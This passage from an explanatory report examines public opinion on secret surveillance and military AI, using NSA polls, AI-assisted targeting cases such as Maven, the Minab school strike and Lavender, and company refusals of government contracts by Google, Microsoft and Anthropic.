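| 6–9 June 2013 (phone records only) | Pew Research Center | 56% | 41% |
| June 2013 | Gallup | 37% | 53% |
| 12–16 June 2013 | Pew Research Center | 48% | 47% |
| 17–21 July 2013 | Pew Research Center | 50% | 44% |
| 15–19 January 2014 | Pew, quoted by Lawfare | 40% | 53% |

The 19-point gap between the first two rows is larger than any change over the following seven months. In the last three rows, which use the same question, support held steady for six weeks and then fell by ten points as more disclosures appeared. Exposure therefore led to disapproval, but slowly, and four in ten people still approved.

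Few people were following the news closely. In the first poll, 27% said they were following the phone-records story very closely and 35% not at all. After Obama announced limits on the programme in January 2014, *Obama's NSA Speech Has Little Impact on Skeptical Public* (Pew Research Center, 2014) found that half of the 1,504 adults surveyed had heard nothing about his proposals and another 41% had heard only a little.

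In mid-June 2013, 53% of respondents also thought that the collection of phone and internet data had helped to prevent terrorist attacks. The oversight board later found evidence of success for Section 702 but not for the phone records collection, so people who approved of both because they thought they worked were partly mistaken.

Opinion on the leak itself was just as mixed. Pew Research Center (2014) found that in January 2014, 45% thought Snowden had served the public interest and 43% thought he had harmed it, but 56% wanted the government to prosecute him. Some people evidently thought he had served the public interest and still wanted him prosecuted, which gives future leakers little encouragement.

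### How far the wording moves people

Pew Research Center (2013) tested the effect of wording in a telephone survey of 2,002 adults between 11 and 21 July 2013. Interviewers asked whether people favoured or opposed a government programme, and randomly varied four details to make sixteen versions of the question: whether the programme collected records of communications or their content, whether it covered phone calls or emails, whether the question mentioned court approval, and whether it mentioned terrorism.

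Mentioning court approval raised support for the NSA's data collection by 12 points, and describing the programme as part of anti-terrorism efforts raised it by 9, according to Slate's *How to Get More People to Approve of the NSA's Data Snooping* (2013). Whether the government collected phone calls or emails made no difference, and no version of the question won majority support, according to the Utah broadcaster KSL. Each comparison was between two groups of about 1,000 people, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain either effect, and both are large for such small changes in wording.

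The experiment is a limited guide to what people think of oversight. Pew compared a question that mentioned a court with one that did not, and some people who heard the second version may have assumed that a court was involved. The phrase "with court approval" also doesn't describe what the court does, and the court that approved the phone-records programme had heard only the government's side. The 12-point difference measures how much a reassuring description raises support, whether or not the oversight is any good.

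Claims about military usefulness have a similar effect. In survey experiments published in 2016, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans were much more willing to use autonomous weapons if this would protect US troops, and more willing to develop them if other countries were doing so.

Secrecy is harder to test, since people who are told about a secret programme in a survey judge it as one that has already been exposed. Their answers are still useful, because an official deciding whether to start such a programme has to predict the same reaction. In the probability model, surveys can help estimate d, the chance of disapproval after exposure, but not p, the chance of exposure.

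### Human control over weapons

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the broadest survey on military AI, compares uses that differ in how deadly they are and how much they leave to the machine. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated six uses from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three, such as analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes, did not involve killing. The other three were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and operating a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units "without human intervention".

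In all nine countries, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and rated the fully autonomous system lowest. Its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain, where it was 3.89. Removing the human lowered support much more for lethal uses than for non-lethal ones.

General attitudes to AI best predicted support for military AI. On average, each additional point of belief that AI benefits society went with 0.45 points more support, and each additional point of willingness to use military force went with 0.17 points more. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no relationship with support for the six uses combined, though it predicted opposition to the fully autonomous system. People who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive, perhaps because they feared facing an enemy that had it. The survey can't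 show whether any of these attitudes caused the support.

The study also cannot show how people would react to a real failure. Its questions described systems working as intended, and the autonomous system was defensive, which probably made it sound more acceptable than a machine sent out to attack. The interviews also took place before the United States began air strikes on Iran, for which it reportedly used AI to select targets.

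Polls in the United States after that found more opposition. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, found that 36% supported and 51% opposed the military "using AI to select military targets". For military surveillance "for security purposes", 45% were in support and 44% opposed. Among Gen Z (defined as people born from 1997 to 2008), 69% opposed AI target selection, while people born before 1946 supported it by 47% to 32%. The war may explain the contrast with January, but so may Quinnipiac's different question and its use of phone interviews.

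Most Americans think a human should make the final decision to use lethal force. In a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults on 25 February 2026, 79% agreed that this should always be the case, including 81% of Democrats and 81% of Republicans, according to ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). In another Morning Consult poll of 2,200 adults on 6–8 March, 75% wanted meaningful human judgement in such decisions. Rocco (2026) reported this result for an advocacy group that favours limits on AI, in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*.

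Such agreement restrains the armed forces less than it seems to. An officer who spends a few seconds approving each target has still made the final decision, which is the condition 79% endorsed. The poll had no question about how much time or information the officer should have. Opinion is more divided on autonomous weapons themselves. In the ITIF poll, 21% supported developing and deploying them, 49% would research them without deploying them, and 13% opposed even the research. Gallup found that 48% opposed US development of them. *Adopting AI* (2023) found that Americans already supported autonomous weapons less than autonomous surgery, vehicles or cyber defence in both 2018 and 2020.

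AI surveillance at home drew more concern than military surveillance. ITIF's poll found that 54% thought AI-powered mass surveillance too dangerous, while 30% thought it necessary for safety, and 70% agreed that monitoring Americans with AI without a warrant violates the Constitution. People who think warrants should be required may not know that the FBI can search Section 702 data for information about Americans without one.

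### Party loyalty

People often take their view of a secret programme from the politicians they trust. In January 2006, when Bush was president, 75% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats thought it acceptable for the NSA to listen to suspected terrorists' calls without a court's approval. In June 2013, under Obama, 52% of Republicans and 64% of Democrats accepted the tracking of phone records. The programmes differed, and the later question mentioned court orders. But mentioning the courts raised approval in Pew's wording experiment, while Republican approval fell 23 points between the two surveys, so the change of president explains the fall better than the change of question does.

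The same thing may have happened in the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which refused to allow its AI model Claude to be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. As the dispute came to a head, ITIF asked people in general terms whether technology companies have a responsibility to limit how their products are used, even against the government's wishes, and 67% said yes, including 65% of Republicans. When asked to choose between company limits and full access for the military, 53% chose the limits, including 43% of Republicans.

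From 8 to 12 March, Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) asked 1,541 registered voters to choose between Anthropic and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Anthropic had the support of 47% and Hegseth 31%. Democrats favoured Anthropic by 78% to 4%, and Republicans favoured Hegseth by 62% to 14%. Hegseth's name can't account for the whole difference between the polls, because the questions and samples differed and the dispute had moved on. A fair test of its effect would have given half the voters the same question without his name. In May, Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) described the dispute without naming any politician and reported praise for Anthropic across party lines. But its question said the government had "blacklisted" the company, which invites sympathy.

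Most people were not following this dispute either. In the ITIF poll, 56% had heard little or nothing about it and 12% had heard a lot. Poll results can depend as much on who is interviewed as on how the questions are worded. EMI Research Solutions (2026) asked whether AI companies should work with the government on defence and found 31% in favour, but support ranged from 22% to 42% depending on which company had recruited the online respondents.

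### What people did

Studies of behaviour avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on how a question is worded or on what people are willing to tell an interviewer. In a 2016 study, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney counted views of 48 Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles covered subjects that the US Department of Homeland Security associated with terrorism, such as al-Qaeda and car bombs. After June 2013, views fell by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the method, and a rising trend became a falling one. Comparison groups of less sensitive articles showed no similar break.

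Part of the drop may have been a return to normal, because the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 had probably sent more readers to such articles. But that can't easily explain a decline lasting more than a year. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found that people in the United States and forty of its trading partners also searched Google less for words they thought might get them into trouble with the American government.

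These studies measure caution that polls taken in the same weeks missed. An American could tell Pew that the tracking was acceptable and still decide not to read about car bombs. But the page-view counts don't show how many people changed their habits or what they thought of the NSA, and avoiding an article has no consequences for officials. The 1.9 million people who opted out of sharing their NHS data sent a clearer message, because the health service had to count them.

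### Why disapproval rarely decides a vote

Polls generally give mild and strong preferences the same weight, but the ITIF poll measured how worried people were. It found that 54% were very concerned about weapons that select and fire on targets by themselves. Between 53% and 56% were very concerned about each of the other five dangers listed, including misinformation, which suggests a general unease about AI rather than a priority that would decide a vote.

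Suppose, with invented numbers, that 53% of voters disapprove of a programme and one in fifty of those would change their vote over it. About 1% of the electorate would switch, and the net effect would be smaller if some supporters of the programme switched the other way. The Dutch and Swiss referendums were unusual because people could vote on a single issue without also choosing a government.

Legislators can therefore vote against their own supporters at little risk. Demand Progress, a group that campaigns against warrantless surveillance, found in a poll of voters that 46% of Democrats did not want Congress to renew the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act at all and 9% wanted it renewed unchanged. Leading Democrats on intelligence issues have still been trying to renew Section 702 of the act before the new Congress meets. Demand Progress has a stake in the result, but even a large error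 would leave few Democrats in favour of renewing the law unchanged.

Officials may nevertheless fear opinion that doesn't yet exist. In 1961 the political scientist V. O. Key called this latent opinion, meaning the views people would form if an opponent or a newspaper drew their attention to something. A legislator can't know in advance which vote will feature in a rival's advertisement, and one who won by a single point has reason to worry about 1% of the electorate. In July 2013, when Pew found the public split by 50% to 44%, the House came within 12 votes of defunding the phone-records programme, although surveillance had not decided any election. Zegart's officials likewise dreaded a congressional hearing that had not happened.

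This argument is right about legislators and officials whose programmes are already public, but weaker for secret programmes. An official planning a secret programme could take reassurance from the 2013 polls, in which Americans were at first almost evenly divided over the news that the NSA held the phone records of nearly every American. A planner of military AI who read Jungherr and colleagues would find serious public resistance only to machines that kill without human approval. Officials who rely on such evidence would avoid that use, or at least avoid calling it that, and expect the public to tolerate most others.

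### Whether silence is consent

Silence can be evidence of acceptance when people know roughly what is happening, have a practical way to object, and don't expect to suffer for objecting. The US phone records programme partly met those conditions after June 2013. It was public, and people could write to Congress or join a lawsuit, but most did neither. It is reasonable to say that many tolerated it. But Penney's results suggest that some kept quiet out of caution, and a lack of protest doesn't distinguish them from people who were content.

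Before June 2013, public silence about surveillance was not evidence of what people thought of it, because almost nobody outside government knew there was anything to object to. British silence about how the intelligence agencies train AI models is much closer to that case, since only 15% of adults are fully aware that the agencies can collect data on them without their knowledge.

A government can test whether people would consent to a secret programme if they knew about it, without revealing operations. It can describe that kind of programme to a random sample of citizens, including its error rate and the people it affects. The Turing Institute's study found that learning about safeguards reassured people, which gives some support to the prediction that they would consent. But a survey that described only the safeguards would prove little. Even if a majority approved after an honest description,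 their consent would cover only the programme described. Among British respondents, 79% supported using personal data against terrorism, but only 28% supported sharing it with companies.

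## Cases of AI used to choose military targets

Unlike polls, reports of real strikes show how armed forces use AI under pressure, but the cases that become public are not a representative sample. An army may publicise a system it is proud of, an insider may leak details of one that troubles them, or reporters may investigate a strike that went badly wrong. Cases in which an officer rejects a bad recommendation and nobody dies usually go unreported.

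Casualty counts are a poor substitute for records of which strikes used AI, as Somalia shows. US forces began using Maven's image-recognition software there in December 2017. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation conducted with the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that the software made strikes more accurate or less harmful. Bot Mutiny's summary of the investigation, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), reports that Airwars recorded 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths in the two years before Maven arrived, and 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths in the two years after.

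At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so about two-thirds of the increase came from more strikes and the rest from more civilian deaths per strike. Maven may have contributed to both. But shortly before it arrived, Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed a rule requiring near certainty that no civilian would die. Shabibi acknowledges other factors like this, and adds that the Pentagon so rarely discloses which strikes used AI that outsiders can hardly establish its role. The figures are evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, but they don't show that it made them deadlier.

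### How Maven grew

The Pentagon started Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, because analysts could not watch it all. Google was the original technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then built a much larger system. According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, the system combines data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. On screen, yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and places commanders have ruled out striking. The software also suggests which weapon to use against each target.

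Until February 2024, the public knew that Maven existed but not which strikes relied on it. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that the software had helped to identify targets in Iraq. Airwars describes this as the US military's first public statement of the kind about individual strikes. Up to three civilians reportedly died in the strikes, and the Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty in a review that it released quietly. Maven kept growing after the disclosure, and by March 2026 it had more than 20,000 active users, four times as many as two years earlier.

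On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, signed a memo to make Maven a "program of record" by 30 September. This status gives a program its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget, so it no longer has to compete for experimental money. Feinberg signed the memo nine days after an American missile hit a school on the first day of the war with Iran. By September every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations around the world, used Maven, and officials were extending it to logistics, supply and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*.

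Reports often mix up the sums involved in Maven. According to a Tom's Hardware headline, investment in it grew from $480 million to $13 billion, but the article gives four figures that cover different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|
| $480 million | Initial Maven Smart System contract | May 2024 |
| $1.3 billion | Raised ceiling on Maven contract | May 2025 |
| $10 billion | Army agreement that combines 75 Palantir contracts | July 2025 |
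| $13.4 billion | All Pentagon spending on AI and autonomy | Fiscal year 2026 |

Only the first two figures are for Maven alone, and about 70% of the last figure is for drones. A contract's ceiling is the most that the Pentagon may spend under it, not what it has spent.

### Pace and accuracy

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, calculate that this was more than double the pace at the start of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They put the total at 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and report that Maven's managers have since spoken of 5,000 targets in one day.

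Staffing figures give some idea of how much human attention each target gets. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly used about 20 people to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the Iraq war. If the output was the same, each target received about a hundredth of the human time, so an hour of work became 36 seconds. Some of the lost time had gone to clerical work, such as copying coordinates between systems, and cutting that probably did no harm, but people had also used some of it to look again at a target.

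The last public accuracy figures date from 2024, before the war. In the same corps's evaluations, Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. A misidentified object does not necessarily lead to a mistaken strike, because identification is only one step towards an attack and people review the result. Maven has also changed since then. Kane and Chaudhry point out that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed or widened, and the Pentagon has halved the testing office that might have measured it independently.

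### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, American Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that United Nations investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Some early reports gave totals above 170.

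The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of the base. Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that a wall had separated the two by 2016, according to Air Force Times. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, in The Business Standard, reports that Reuters found the school also had its own website. American databases still listed the site as military.

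Most of what the public knows about the reasons for the Minab school strike comes from officials who described the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry to Bloomberg. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, summarises their account as a chain of failures: old intelligence, a wrong classification, rushed work and heavy reliance on AI. Erfan (2026), also summarising Bloomberg's report in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, says an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike. CNN's sources said officers had bypassed repeated warnings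 to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

### Was it an AI error?

Nothing published so far suggests that an image-recognition model misidentified the school as a barracks. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared old and new satellite pictures. Kane and Chaudhry also blame broader failures in the targeting system rather than a specific AI error. The Asser Institute's legal analysis, *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran*, cites a *New York Times* report that the strike had not necessarily involved the part of Maven that runs on Anthropic's model Claude.

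Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours, and some at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It did not flag the bad record for the school. If these accounts are right, officers were relying on a check that the software did not perform.

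US forces might have hit the school even without Maven, because the database would still have been wrong. In 1999, long before Maven, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had used outdated maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. But planners with fewer targets and more time would have had a better chance of finding the 2019 note or looking at a recent picture. Maven therefore probably contributed by making the pace possible and by reassuring its users, though the original mistake was human. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI, goes further than the findings in the article.

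Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that doesn't show how much the person knew or had time to find out.

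### The report that waited for the election

Trump suggested on 9 March that Iran might have its own Tomahawks. Two days later *The New York Times* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a similar account from *The Washington Post*'s sources. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, conceded on 19 May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. On 1 July AP (2026) noted that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally published any findings.

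Within two weeks, 46 Democratic senators and more than 120 Democratic members of the House had written to the Pentagon about the strike, and the House members asked whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the findings showed a violation of the laws of war, not "a blameless mistake". In September a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The investigators had written to Washington three times and got no reply.

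In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the Pentagon's report at least until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The report had been nearly complete for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November, when O'Connor reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

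If Bloomberg's sources are right, the delay is good evidence that officials feared public opinion. But they responded by hiding information until voters could no longer use it, rather than by choosing targets more slowly. In terms of the earlier inequality, they reduced S, the cost of disapproval, by postponing exposure. Trump and his vice president, JD Vance, have acknowledged that the war probably contributed to the Republicans' losses in November. But the war had also effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz to most oil tankers, so the election is weak evidence of how voters reacted to the school strike. No official has publicly faced punishment for the strike.

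The one known change to the software is a function Palantir added to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. If it works, it could make strikes safer, since a computer can compare satellite pictures of thousands of sites when people don't have time to. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so don't get them. But Palantir now sees some commercial value in them. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) links the company's emphasis on civilian protection to the challenge it expects from a divided Washington.

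*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a Foreign Policy in Focus commentary, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit or a public account after the Pentagon's AI-assisted targeting has done grave harm to civilians.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Israel's armed forces publicised one of their targeting systems, and insiders exposed another. The publicised system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures to strike. In November 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza, the military described it on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. Earlier that year, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said Gospel had produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021, compared with the 50 or so a year that analysts had previously found in Gaza.

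In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, and its Hebrew partner Local Call published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, an AI system the Israeli army used to mark people as suspected militants. The officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 Palestinians at its peak, and that a manual check of several hundred cases had found it wrong about 10% of the time. In the first weeks of the war, they said, reviewers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior suspect, and that it often bombed suspects at home because they were easier to find there.

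If the 10% error rate is accurate, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on its list. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed the whole list in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. These totals are rough, because the error rate came from a single sample and nobody has published how many of the people listed the army attacked.

The military denied much of this. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said that it did not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who was one. The second claim is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture in Tel Aviv, in which an officer from the military's signals intelligence unit described a tool that learned the characteristics of known Hamas members and searched for other people who shared them. The military also said that its analysts had to examine each target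 independently. The rules may well have required this, while the officers were describing what they and their colleagues did.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the reports deeply troubled him, and human rights groups called for investigations. But the people with the most reason to object lived in Gaza and could not vote in Israel. No Israeli official has publicly lost their job over either system, and the military has not announced that it stopped using them.

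Israel later tightened some of its rules on strikes. *The New York Times* reported in December 2024 that the military had loosened the rules sharply after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. From that November, amid an international outcry and a need to conserve ammunition, it halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in a strike on a low-ranking militant, but the rules remained much looser than before the war. +972's sources also said that the army had stopped bombing junior suspects in their homes. Some credited American pressure, and one said the army did not want to waste bombs on them.

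The November change came five months before the public heard of Lavender, so the leak can't have caused it. Foreign governments and protesters were reacting to the destruction and the number of dead, which they could see without knowing how the army chose its targets. A secret targeting system can provoke disapproval through its results, whereas people under secret surveillance may never notice that an agency is reading their messages.

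### Did publicity change the rules?

Maven's history supports the view that publicity brings little restraint. The programme grew after the Google protest of 2018, after Moore's statement in 2024 and after Minab. Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 strategy memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and gave a new board the power to waive testing requirements. Congress's defence act for fiscal year 2026 authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a governance committee for military AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the Pentagon had missed the deadlines for all three by August.

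However, the United States has kept Pentagon Directive 3000.09, a 2012 rule updated in 2023 that requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The same defence act declares decisions about targeting and launching weapons to be inherently governmental and requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive. These rules match public opinion fairly closely, since Jungherr and colleagues found that people objected most to systems that kill without human intervention.

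But the match doesn't prove that the public caused the rules. The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch published its first major report on "killer robots", too soon for the report to have prompted it. Commanders also had their own reasons to keep people in control. In 2003 American Patriot missile batteries, working in a largely automatic mode, shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Public opposition has probably done more to make the directive hard to abandon than to create it.

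Neither the directive nor the poll questions about human control specify how much time or information a person must have before approving a target, so Maven can comply with the directive however fast it works. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that reviewers had very little time for each target and that mistakes would follow. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, warned in MyJoyOnline that people who let software do their critical thinking come to rely on it.

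Publicity had a clearer effect on the protection of civilians. In 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, and the military defended it until reporters showed whom it had killed. Their investigation and others by the press led the Pentagon to adopt a plan in 2022 to reduce harm to civilians, set up a centre to support it, and hire specialists. The next defence secretary, Hegseth, dismissed most of these specialists, who might have questioned the target in Minab, within months of taking office and before the war with Iran.

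From January, Democrats will lead the committees that oversee the Pentagon, so they can subpoena its report on Minab instead of relying on letters, as they did in the minority. They will find it harder to learn how often Maven was wrong elsewhere. According to Kane and Chaudhry, nobody can say how many of its identifications during the campaign were correct.

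## Cases of companies and employees refusing government work

Many people who objected to AI-assisted strikes in Gaza and Iran could not vote in the countries that carried them out. The companies that sold software to those countries could object more directly by no longer supplying it.

Governments buy much of their most advanced AI from a few companies that also sell to the public. These companies depend on engineers who can find other jobs and customers who can switch to a rival, so disapproval can hurt them without a vote or a court case. Their staff may also learn of a secret use before any journalist or legislator does. In the earlier inequality, a supplier's objection can raise both p, the chance of exposure, and S, the loss to the officials responsible. But S rises only if the agency can't easily buy the same thing elsewhere.

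### Google and Maven

Google's managers expected objections when the company joined Maven in 2017, so they kept quiet about the work rather than turning it down. In an internal email that *The New York Times* published the following year, Fei-Fei Li, then chief scientist for AI at Google's cloud business, urged colleagues to avoid "at ALL COSTS" any mention of AI when they announced the contract.

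Employees found out anyway, and the technology site Gizmodo reported Google's role in March 2018. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. Google replied that the software only flagged images for people to review. The signatories thought the military could use the same technology to help kill people, and that the work would damage users' trust in Google around the world.

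In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles in which Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google said it would still work with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. That October it also withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles.

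Robert Work, who had set up Maven as deputy defence secretary, replied that the employees had thought about the lives Maven might take but not the American and allied lives it might save. He also pointed out that Google had opened an AI centre in China, whose research could reach the Chinese military. That was a fair challenge to a company that had refused its own government on principle.

Maven continued after Google withdrew. Palantir took on the work and built the much larger system that US forces later used in Iran. The protest may have had more effect on policy. Within months, a Pentagon advisory board began to draft ethical principles for military AI, which the department adopted in February 2020. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, Hegseth announced the end of what he called "utopian idealism" in military AI.

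In February 2025 Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, and James Manyika, a senior executive, argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies sharing their values should help support national security. Staff had lost some of their influence by then. Google had dismissed about 50 people in April 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with Israel.

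### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft refused a customer it had already supplied for years. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, people in the unit summed up their goal as "a million calls an hour". SecurityWeek notes that the Associated Press had reported earlier that year on the Israeli military's use of Azure in the war.

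In May 2025, under pressure from employees who wanted it to end its Israeli military contracts, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It opened a second review after the August reports. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, including the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft disabled specific cloud storage and AI subscriptions because its standard terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. It continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

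Microsoft does not read its customers' files in this kind of investigation, so the reviewers relied on the company's own accounts, emails and contracts. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain under its privacy commitments. A supplier that clearly prohibits mass surveillance can still depend on a leak to learn that a customer has broken the rule. The privacy commitment is reasonable, since few customers would use a cloud company that read their data, but it means a supplier's terms do little to expose secret programmes.

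The cut-off also came too late to do the unit much harm. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's report that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, and neither the Israeli military nor Amazon commented. A senior defence source told The Jerusalem Post that Microsoft's decision was not harming operations. Israeli officials had an interest in saying so, but the unit did have about seven weeks to prepare between the first report and the cut-off.

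Employees probably influenced Microsoft's decision. Smith addressed the announcement to them and acknowledged that many cared about the subject. But in August the company had dismissed four people over protests at its headquarters, including a sit-in in Smith's office.

### What Anthropic would not allow

Anthropic ruled out two uses of its AI model Claude in advance, whereas Microsoft acted after press reports that a customer was breaking its terms. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a version for national security work since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms were looser than those for the public, and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

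In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". In January Hegseth ordered similar wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where mistakes could be grave, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

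On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree, or he would designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would exclude it from defence work. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon, and Hegseth said that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

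OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, drew criticism from users and staff after it moved to take Anthropic's place, announcing its own Pentagon agreement within hours. Within days, it revised the wording to state that the military would not intentionally use its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Meanwhile, Claude rose to the top of Apple's US app chart. In a leaked internal message, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He had a commercial interest in saying so, but the word "intentionally" does leave room for incidental collection of Americans' data, as the disputes over Section 702 show.

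### Should a company set limits for an army?

Hegseth's main argument was democratic: he wrote that the president and the American people would decide the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a private company because they dislike its views on war. A company's principles might also be worse than the law. If one firm can refuse to help with mass surveillance, another can refuse to help defend an ally because it wants to protect its sales in the attacking country. If every supplier had its own rules, an officer's options would depend partly on which model the department bought.

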